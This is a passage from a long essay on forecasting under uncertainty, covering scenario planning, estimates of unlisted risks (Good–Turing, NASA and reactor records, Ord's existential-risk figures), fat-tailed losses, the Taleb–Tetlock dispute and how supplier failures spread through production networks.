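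The division makes her numbers add up, but it assumes that she exaggerated both by the same proportion. Her original 30% may have been too low because she hadn't thought of a factory fire, which is the mistake people made with the shortened fault trees. Or the 50% may be too high because each stoppage now has a vivid cause, just as the invasion gave the diplomatic break one. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that even if we know added detail has changed an estimate, we don't know which of the two estimates is wrong, or by how much.

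Scenarios can therefore distort belief in two ways. Readers of a single detailed story may become overconfident in it and give too little weight to what it omits. If they read many stories, they may find all of them believable and spread their belief too widely to tell which futures deserve more preparation. For example, adding a war over Taiwan to a forecast can prompt readers to consider a risk they had overlooked, but it can also make the war seem likelier than the evidence warrants.

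Slovic and colleagues gave a real example of the second problem. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms could cause contamination. At first, people praised them for acting responsibly. As the debate grew, the most frightening stories received the most publicity, and many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

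### What scenarios are for

Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers pictured the world, so he would not have judged a set of them by whether its probabilities added up to 100%. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, has defended scenarios on similar grounds. In this view, managers plan for too narrow a range of futures, and a believable story about something outside that range can make them question assumptions they would not question after reading a table of numbers. The persuasive power of a causal story, which was a source of error in the Istanbul experiment, is useful for this purpose.

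People often give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues described experiments in which people gave a lower and an upper bound for some unknown quantity and were supposed to be 98% sure that the truth lay between them. The truth fell outside the bounds 20% to 50% of the time, rather than 2%. Experts can be just as overconfident. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of including the true height. None of the seven ranges included it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and their errors had been independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1%.

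Tetlock's result doesn't refute the defence, because probabilities that add up to 120% do little harm to planners who only want to know whether a plan would survive each scenario. The UK Government Office for Science uses its five stories this way. The excess matters when planners must divide a limited budget among the scenarios, because money spent preparing for an earthquake can't be spent preparing for a blockade.

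A large randomised trial partly answers the question of whether scenario exercises improve judgement. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, and one of the competing teams, which included Tetlock, built experiments into it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. In the first year, the team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

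The scenario module taught people to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability module taught people to start from reference classes (groups of similar past cases) and to average several estimates. The forecasters then gave probabilities for political events around the world, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 2012. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives 90% to the right answer scores 0.02, and one who gives 90% to the wrong answer scores 1.62.

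Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, but probability training improved it more, and the researchers kept only the probability training in the second year. The benefit of scenario training depended on timing. Among people who worked alone, those with scenario training averaged 0.41 in the first week of a question, while untrained forecasters averaged 0.44 (lower scores are better). In the middle two weeks, both groups averaged 0.40. Thinking of more possibilities may help most before much news has arrived. Among forecasters who worked in teams, those with scenario training did slightly worse in the last week than untrained forecasters.

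This is better evidence than a celebrated success like Shell's because the researchers assigned the training at random. But to correct for the error Tetlock had found earlier, their scenario module also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from imagining futures and how much came from the warnings.

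The trial also has little bearing on Wack's work with managers. Wack held a long series of discussions inside a company, while the trial gave volunteers a short online lesson and measured the accuracy of their forecasts, not the quality of plans. Most important for overlooked risks, the organisers wrote the questions, so nobody had to think of the possibility that Berlusconi might resign. Such a tournament can test whether scenario training helps people estimate the probability of an event more accurately once someone has raised it, but not whether it helps them discover a failure that nobody has listed.

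### Events without a recognised cause

James Derbyshire and George Wright argued in 2014 that scenario planning itself makes overlooked risks difficult to discover. A team usually starts with the forces it thinks will shape the future and works out what they might cause. Every event in its stories therefore has a cause that the team recognised, and writing more stories this way does not reveal events whose causes it missed.

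The psychological experiments strengthen this criticism. Even if an author includes an unexplained event, readers will probably find it less believable than one with a cause, as they did with the flood. The author then has a reason to invent a cause, which makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true, and may lead readers to prepare for that cause instead of for the event. Adding a category for everything else doesn't solve the problem either, since the students and mechanics had one and assigned it too little probability.

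Wack's "three-miracles" scenario suggests that Derbyshire and Wright's criticism applies much more to teams that reason forwards from causes than to teams that start with a result. Wack's team worked backwards from an assumed supply of oil and could see that any sizeable disruption would cause a shortage, without knowing what the disruption would be. They still had to understand how the oil market worked. Derbyshire and Wright wanted to add planning by effects to scenario methods, not to abolish scenarios.

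But a team that works backwards has to choose a result to start from. The choice was easy for Shell because an oil company obviously depends on oil. The AI Futures team had no reason to start from a coup set off by lie detectors until a player in its war game proposed the detectors.

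## Estimating the chance of failures nobody has listed

A forecaster may be able to estimate the chance of a failure that isn't on their list, even without knowing what it would be. Insurers can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because they have records of past fires. Forecasters have no such records for the failures missing from their lists, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often new kinds of failure have appeared before.

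### Counting what has happened only once

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on a version of this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. They wanted to estimate what statisticians now call the missing mass, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines as the total probability of the types that have not yet appeared in a sample. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

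If a manufacturer has recorded 40 supply disruptions, and 12 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next disruption will be of a new type is about 12/40, or 30%.

The method uses past disruptions to stand in for the next one. Suppose the manufacturer removes one disruption from the record and treats it as the next to arrive. Its type will be new to the other 39 only if that type occurred once. If the manufacturer repeats this for each of the 40 disruptions, the removed one will be of a new type 12 times. This is a fair test only if disruptions are independent of one another and the probability of each type stays the same.

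Even then, 40 observations are not many. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 40 disruptions, that is a typical error of up to 12 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 20% or 40%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with a much smaller systematic error, but its results vary more from sample to sample. It would not help this manufacturer much, because Good–Turing's systematic error is at most 2.5 percentage points here and most of the uncertainty is random. A longer record reduces the random error, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error without some assumption about the underlying probabilities.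 This matters most when the forecaster wants to know whether the missing mass is 1% or 0.1%.

Biologists use the method to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to find most of the variants in a population. Genomes sampled at random come fairly close to meeting the assumptions, but supply disruptions don't. Suppose a single war caused six of the manufacturer's twelve one-off types. If the manufacturer counts the war as one event, it has 35 events and seven one-off types, and the estimate falls to 20%. The assumption of stability fails when the manufacturer changes suppliers or adopts a new technology, because the old record then describes a different business.

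The answer also depends on how finely the manufacturer sorts its disruptions. Nearly every disruption is new if each fire at each plant counts as a separate type, but none is if they are all filed under "late delivery". One sensible rule is to put two disruptions in the same type if the same preparation would have helped with both, but this is a practical choice that can't be derived mathematically.

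The 30% applies to each disruption, not to each year. If the 40 disruptions happened over ten years, the manufacturer should expect about 1.2 disruptions of new types per year, which makes the chance of at least one in a given year about 70%. Its planners may already have thought of some of these types, such as a blockade, without having experienced them. The share of failures nobody has listed is therefore smaller than 30%, and the calculation does not show how much damage they would do.

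### Old predictions and later accidents

In a probabilistic risk assessment of a rocket or reactor, engineers systematically identify the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate how likely each one is, and add up the probabilities. The total excludes any sequence they missed. If accidents later happen more often than predicted, the difference is a rough measure of what the engineers missed or misjudged.

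NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 missions and suffered two fatal losses, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) collects earlier estimates of the risk. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than 1%. A year later, another consultant made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's partial assessments gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. Two accidents are too few to show which of these later estimates was best, since even at 1 in 234 there would have been an 11% chance of at least two losses.

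After the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, analysts used the latest risk model to estimate the danger at each past launch, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated without what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They estimated that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown. But if the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of the first 24 flights all returning safely would have been only about 12%, so either NASA was lucky or the model overstates the early danger.

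Engineers already knew about the dangers that caused both accidents. The O-rings that sealed the joints of Challenger's booster rockets could fail in the cold, and foam from Columbia's external fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Engineers underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. NASA's phrase "unknown and underappreciated risks" covers both risks nobody has listed and known risks that were underestimated, and the factor of five does not separate them.

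The record of nuclear reactors gives better evidence of causes that were missing from the analysis. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents in which a core melted (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had predicted one per 20,000, so the observed rate was four times as high. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had left out of its estimate. At Chernobyl, the operators took wrong actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover.

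If the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more such accidents. But the study was about American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. The count also treats Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event. Counting its three core melts separately would raise the rate to about one per 3,000 reactor-years.

New systems are usually the most dangerous. Across fifteen families of launch vehicle, 21 of the first 75 launches (28%) failed, compared with about 7% over the longer run. For the four vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers corrected the faults that appeared. Corrections can also create new risks. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam to the Shuttle's tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and total risk rose by about 80% in the hindsight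 model.

NASA's projects had long kept reserves for cost and weight, but not for the probability of an accident. Benjamin and colleagues, with NASA's funding, proposed a margin for it. Managers first set the highest total risk they will accept. They then estimate the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk, and require the known risk to be low enough to leave room for the rest. If the limit is 1 in 100 (an illustrative figure) and the ratio is 4, the known risk must be no more than 1 in 500, since the total will be five times as large. The suggested ratios depend on the system and on the organisation that builds it:

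| Ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk | System |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent uses, and the risk has stopped falling |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but with safety ahead of cost and managers who consult their staff |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety and a hierarchical management |
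| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety and a design well beyond what its builders understand |

Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio rather than a fixed amount because a repair made after one accident often prevents others. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from micrometeoroids and space debris.

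The ratios come from only a few programmes, mostly space programmes, and Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying them to an assessment that knowingly omits important risks. That would rule out using them for most scenario forecasts. Adding up the chances of three possible shocks is far from a full risk assessment, even if the forecaster then multiplies the sum by five.

### When the argument may be wrong

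Some possible catastrophes have no track record because they have never happened. Scientists then calculate the risk from theory, and the answer is sometimes extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a number is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

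P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The overall risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The second is the risk if that argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which brings the total risk to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

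A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1–2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate by dividing an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, then multiplying the chances that each is good enough. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a fault in the calculations, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

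Ord and colleagues argue that if a calculated risk is one in a billion and the argument behind it is flawed, the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. For ordinary probabilities, they accept that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the possibility of error, even if no argument can remove it. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Two arguments that depend on the same theory give much less protection, because one mistake in the theory would undermine both.

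The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess because someone who learns that an argument is wrong still doesn't know what is true instead. If each of the two one in 1,000 figures could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for producing a new estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability, even if the machine is perfectly safe.

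Correcting for possible flaws in the reasoning can matter even for the moderate probabilities in scenario forecasts. Ord and colleagues think the correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. That is true when flaws are rare, but the reasoning behind a scenario forecast is much less reliable than a published calculation in physics. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 5% chance of a long chip shortage, but there is a 25% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the true chance would be 20%. The overall chance of a shortage is then almost 9%.

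### Ord's one in 30

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in 30 chance that some unforeseen human-caused risk will lead to an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no escape. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, by the blogger MichaelA, compares this estimate with Ord's others. Ord gave one in 10 to AI that is not aligned with human values, one in 50 to "other" human-caused risks such as nanotechnology, and about one in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. He therefore considered unforeseen human-caused risks about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

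Ord's one in 30 is a judgement about how strongly the available evidence supports a belief, not a calculated figure. Humanity has survived natural dangers for thousands of centuries, so the risk from them in any one century must be small. No such record exists for human-caused dangers, because most of the technologies that worry Ord are less than a hundred years old or do not exist yet. Few people in 1920 would have listed nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI among the main threats to humanity, so it is reasonable to expect the next hundred years to add something to the list. But this argument only suggests that the chance is not tiny, and it supports one in 10 or one in 200 about as well as one in 30.

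Ord warned readers to trust only the order of magnitude, and said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range from about one in 10 to one in 90. MichaelA thought even this was surprisingly precise for such a subject. A commenter on the post added that nobody can test the accuracy of these estimates, since they concern very few events, most of them unlikely and far in the future. The decades since 1945 don't help test them either. At a constant hazard rate of one in 30 per century, the chance of getting through eighty years without such a catastrophe would be 97%, and at ten times that rate it would still be 76%.

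The fault-tree experiments suggest that most people give too little probability to a catch-all category for whatever isn't listed. Ord put the overall risk at one in six and gave his catch-all category about a fifth of that. He may have avoided the error or overcorrected for it, but there is no complete list of risks to check his estimate against.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) makes another criticism by applying the "optimizer's curse" to rankings of such threats. When a forecaster guesses many small probabilities and ranks them, the top threat is usually there partly because the forecaster overestimated it. In titotal's simulation, the estimate for the top threat was typically more than 50,000 times too high, or somewhat over 100 times with milder assumptions. According to titotal, the 50,000 factor could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and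 the blog post is not a rigorous scientific article. The criticism applies most directly to AI, which is at the top of Ord's list. It applies less well to unforeseen risks, because Ord did not choose them from many candidates for having the highest probability.

People also disagree about whether to act on such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are of no use to governments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough expert probabilities in general. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and decision-makers can't avoid rough judgements when doing nothing is one of the options. Both sides are partly right about Ord's estimate. A government that believed either end of his range would want some general preparation for the unexpected,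 but the range is far too wide to base a budget on.

### Why past averages mislead

The size of the damage is often harder to estimate than the chance of a failure, because losses from wars, pandemics and many other disasters have heavy tails, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total harm.

If 99 in every 100 disruptions cost the manufacturer with 40 recorded disruptions $1 million and the other one costs $1 billion, the true average is about $11 million. There is a 67% chance that a record of 40 contains no billion-dollar disruption, in which case the manufacturer will calculate an average of $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If the record contains one, the average is $26 million, more than twice the true figure. No record of this length can give an average close to the true one.

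A truly heavy-tailed distribution is worse because it has no largest loss. Statisticians often describe the extreme losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α). The tail exponent, α, measures how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling x cuts the chance of a larger loss to a quarter if α is 2, but only to a half if α is 1. When α is 1, losses between $1 million and $2 million add as much to the expected total as losses between $1 billion and $2 billion. Each further doubling adds the same amount without end, so the average loss is infinite. When α is only a little above 1, the average is finite, but the average of a sample approaches it extremely slowly.

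Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) report in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that, for a Pareto distribution in which 20% of the cases account for 80% of the total, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to make the average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal distribution (the bell curve). They estimate that α is below 1 for deaths in pandemics, which would make the theoretical average infinite. The world's population limits the actual number of deaths, but the average of past pandemics is still a poor guide to the next century. This is partly because a disease spreads by multiplication, so a small error in its estimated growth rate becomes an enormous error in the predicted number of deaths.

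Taleb and colleagues conclude that forecasters should not give a single number for such a quantity. As a cautious rule, they treat anything with α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review, repeats this rule, but Cirillo wrote that part, so it is not independent support. Taleb and colleagues recommend studying the tail instead of predicting an average, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The Dutch design their dykes this way, for the extreme sea levels they can expect rather than the average.

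### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

In the same 2020 paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called "superforecasting" a masquerade. Tetlock and his colleagues developed this programme to find and train unusually accurate forecasters. Its forecasters give probabilities for yes-or-no questions, such as whether casualties will exceed a certain number, but a risk manager needs to know how far casualties could exceed it.

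Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that they had never claimed to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agency that ran their tournaments chose questions that would soon be resolved, about events with a probability of roughly 10% to 90%. The paper argues that improving such forecasts and preparing for catastrophe are complementary, because better forecasters miss fewer real threats and raise fewer false alarms. In a hypothetical example based roughly on tournament results, when both groups catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a disaster, and Tetlock and his co-authors see Taleb's work as an argument for accepting more.

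Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. Let P_K be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K. The expected loss from all events above the threshold is

K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability multiplied by the loss at the threshold. The second accounts for losses beyond the threshold and, for a Pareto distribution, equals the first divided by α − 1. Suppose that two companies each face a 1% chance of a disruption costing more than $1 billion. The first term is $10 million for both. If α is 3 for one company and 1.1 for the other, their expected losses are $15 million and $110 million, so a forecaster who estimated only the 1% chance, even perfectly, would not know which company needed more protection.

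This is a sound objection to using threshold probabilities as a measure of expected harm, but they can still be useful. If a company would take the same precaution against any disruption costing more than $1 billion, it needs to know the probability of exceeding that threshold and may not need to know the shape of the tail. Each side chose an example that favoured its position. Taleb and his co-authors asked whether changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice, and few decisions would depend on that change. Tetlock and his co-authors asked what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, a change that might affect many decisions.

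Tetlock and colleagues conceded that their methods probably become less effective as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks. Such a test is difficult with the usual Brier score, which hardly changes even when two forecasts differ a hundredfold. Forecasters who give an event a 1% and a 0.01% chance score 0.0002 and practically zero if it does not happen, and 1.96 and almost 2.00 if it does. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest logarithmic scoring, which doubles the second forecaster's penalty relative to the first's if the event occurs, but the test still requires waiting for a rare event.

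Tetlock and his co-authors also asked how Taleb's side would choose what to prepare for. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had argued that society should require evidence of no harm before accepting a risk to its survival, rather than wait for evidence of harm. They limited this demand to systemic risks that grow by multiplication, and acknowledged that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and his co-authors replied that sorting serious claims from frivolous ones already involves judging probability. Without that judgement, they argued, anybody with a frightening enough story could stop a new technology, and no government has the resources to prepare fully for every story. Taleb and his co-authors did not answer this in their 2023 reply, which was mainly about the mathematics of tails.

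Extreme value theory is no better than a forecasting tournament at estimating the chance of a failure that nobody has thought of, because it needs data on past events of the same kind. Engineers can use records of past floods to estimate the chance of a larger one, but those records contain no information about the chance that a software fault will open a dam's gates.

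## How a supplier's failure spreads, and when it becomes collapse

Whether a fire, a strike or a flood stops a factory, its customers don't get a part they need. A planner can therefore study the loss of a supplier without knowing what will cause it. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) adds late shipments and misunderstood orders to the ordinary causes. It cites an industry study that recorded 1,069 supply-chain disruptions worldwide in six months of 2018. Factories evidently cope with most disruptions, but occasionally one spreads a long way.

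### From a stopped plant to a stopped customer

When a plant stops, its customers keep working with the parts they have in stock. Their time to survive is how long those parts last, and the plant's time to recover is how long it takes to return to full output. Customers whose time to survive is longer than the plant's time to recover lose only some stock. The others stop too, and their own customers begin to run down stocks. The carmaker Ford compares the two times to find its weak points.

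In an invented example, a valve factory shuts down for eight weeks. A pump maker has three weeks' stock of valves, so it stops for five weeks. A boiler maker has two weeks' stock of pumps, so it stops for three. A housebuilder has four weeks' stock of boilers and doesn't stop. Each firm's stock shortens the interruption for the next.

This assumes that a firm can restart on the day its parts arrive. If each firm needs two weeks to bring back workers and test its machines, the pump maker loses seven weeks (8 − 3 + 2). The boiler maker also loses seven (7 − 2 + 2), and even the housebuilder loses five. A firm shortens the interruption it passes on when its stock lasts longer than its restart takes. Cutting stocks to save money can therefore make a firm lengthen interruptions that it would previously have shortened.

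Losses also spread from a buyer back to its other suppliers. A pump maker that cannot get valves stops ordering motors and casings, so the companies that make those parts lose sales even though their own factories are working normally. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants caused 100 other parts plants to shut, followed by 26 assembly plants. The company's earnings fell by $2.83 billion.

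### Substitutes and shared suppliers

How far a failure spreads depends mostly on whether customers can buy the missing part elsewhere. A firm that needs standard screws can call another supplier the same day. Airbus could not do that for the Trent 900 engines on its A380 airliner, because Rolls-Royce had designed them for that aircraft. After a fire stopped a Philips semiconductor plant in March 2000, the phone maker Ericsson could not get critical components and had to halt production. It lost sales estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars and later left the mobile phone business, though not necessarily because of the fire.

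A firm can protect itself by adding a second supplier, but the protection is weaker if both suppliers depend on the same plant further up the chain. Suppose that each of a firm's two suppliers has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both do is 1%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a chemical plant that serves them both, the chance rises to a little over 5%. Buying from both still helps, but much less than the firm believes. The firm may never find out about the shared plant, because it deals only with its direct suppliers.

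Shared suppliers can make a company depend on its rivals. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) quote the testimony of Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, to a Senate committee in December 2008. He said that the collapse of either or both of Ford's domestic competitors would threaten Ford because their supplier networks overlapped by 80%. Mulally feared that the companies making parts for all three carmakers would fail as well, and he gave this risk more weight than the customers a carmaker would normally expect to gain from a competitor's failure.

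### Why a cheap input can stop expensive output

Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) survey theory on when a shock to a single firm can move the whole economy. Economists had long assumed that such shocks would average out. Much of the newer theory starts from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, the effect of a small shock to one producer on national output is approximately the size of the shock multiplied by that producer's sales as a share of national output. If the sales of some input equal 1% of national output and its supply falls by 10%, national output falls by about 0.1%. The rule is convenient because a forecaster needs only sales figures and can ignore which producers depend on which.

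The rule is reliable only for small shocks. When an input becomes scarce and nothing can replace it, its price rises and its share of spending rises too, so each further loss does more damage than the one before. Hulten's rule uses the share from before the shock. The size of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can use more of one input to make up for having less of another. At an elasticity of zero they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels. The table shows an invented economy that spends 1% of its income on one input and combines it with everything else at a constant elasticity:

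| Share of the input lost | Loss of output by Hulten's rule | Actual loss, elasticity 0.5 | Actual loss, elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| 25% | 0.25% | 0.33% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 1.0% | 18% |

If 1% of the input is lost, all the answers agree. If half is lost, the rule underestimates the fall in output by a factor of two when producers can partly replace the input, and by a factor of 36 when they can barely replace it. If producers must use inputs in fixed proportions, output would halve. This is why helium, which chipmakers need in small amounts, is worrying.

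*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, 2019) extthe Hulten result to include this effect. Hulten's estimate of the logarithmic change in output is λs, where λ is the input's share and s is the logarithmic change in its supply. The next term of the approximation is ½(dλ/ds)s², where dλ/ds measures how the share changes as supply changes. In the last row of the table, at an elasticity of 0.1, adding this term raises the estimated loss from under 1% to about 3%. That is still far below the true 18%, so a forecaster needs the full calculation for a very large loss.

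The elasticity also depends on how much time producers have. A factory that can do nothing about a missing chemical this week may be able to redesign its process in a year. Carvalho, Tahbaz-Salehi and two other economists measured what happened over a period between those two.

### What happened after real disasters

To test whether a supplier's failure harms its customers, researchers need failures that were not caused by the customers or by something that hurt both, such as a recession. Barrot and Sauvagnat used major natural disasters in the United States over thirty years. They identified who supplied whom from the reports of listed American companies, which must disclose any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They treated a supplier as disrupted when a disaster struck the county of its headquarters, and compared its customers' sales growth with that of firms whose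 suppliers had escaped, after allowing for disasters that struck the customers themselves.

After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Their sales did not rise above normal afterwards, so most of the lost sales were never recovered, and their shares lost about 1% of their value. The drop in sales appeared only while the customer and supplier were doing business, so it is unlikely that the disaster had just reduced demand for both.

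The harm also depended on how hard the supplier's product was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured this in three ways: whether the product counted as specialised under a measure based on the economist James Rauch's classification of internationally traded goods, how much the supplier spent on research, and how many patents it held. Customers' sales and share prices fell significantly only when the disaster struck a supplier whose product was hard to replace. Those customers' other suppliers then lost sales too. If they had been making substitutes for the missing part, they should have sold more.

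For each dollar of sales that the stricken suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. This figure can't be used as a multiplier for the whole economy, because it covers only suppliers with one or more very large customers and leaves out competitors who may have picked up some of the lost business. Adding up sales also counts the same part more than once, when its maker sells it and again in the price of the finished product. On the other hand, the researchers located suppliers by their headquarters, where the average supplier had 60% of its employees. They must therefore have counted some suppliers as disrupted when most of their plants were working normally, which would make the measured effect too small.

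Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced a single disaster much further through the network. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck north-east Japan, causing a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so most firms elsewhere felt the disaster only through their suppliers or customers. Carvalho and colleagues used a credit-reporting agency's records, which named the suppliers and customers of about half of Japan's firms, including nearly all those with more than five employees. They compared sales growth among firms separated from the disaster area by different numbers of business links.

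| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Change in sales growth in the following year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | −3.8 |
| Customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Suppliers | −3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |

The effects were even smaller at greater distances. Each figure is relative to a control group of more distant firms. Those firms may have lost a little business or gained some from struggling competitors, so the true losses could be somewhat larger or smaller.

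Carvalho and colleagues fitted a model of the network to their data and estimated that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's growth in the following year. The slowdown in the four prefectures alone would account for only about 0.1 points, because their growth fell by 2.2 points and they made up 4.6% of the economy. When the researchers removed the links between the disaster area and the rest of the country from the model, the estimated national loss fell to 0.21 points. More than half of the damage therefore came through supply chains, though this division depends on the model, since nobody can observe Japan without those links.

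Carvalho and colleagues also used the model to estimate the effects of a major earthquake that seismologists expect in the Tokai region, a manufacturing hub in central Japan. They found a more than 50% chance over thirty years of an earthquake there that cuts growth by 0.48 percentage points, and a more than 10% chance of one that cuts it by up to 2.17 points. A 50% chance over thirty years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.3% a year. Authors tend to leave such an earthquake out of a story, as they do Wack's typhoons, although its likely cost is already fairly well known.

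Other evidence from the same earthquake suggests that firms find it much harder to replace inputs in the first few months than over a year. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that, over a year, Japanese firms could replace one purchased input with another to a small extent. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied the American branches of Japanese multinationals, whose output fell sharply in the months after the earthquake. Elliott and colleagues note that this study found a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that the firms used inputs in close to fixed proportions. The two studies cover different firms, but the difference in time probably explains part of the difference in results. A month-by-month forecast should use the lower estimate.

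### A model with a cliff

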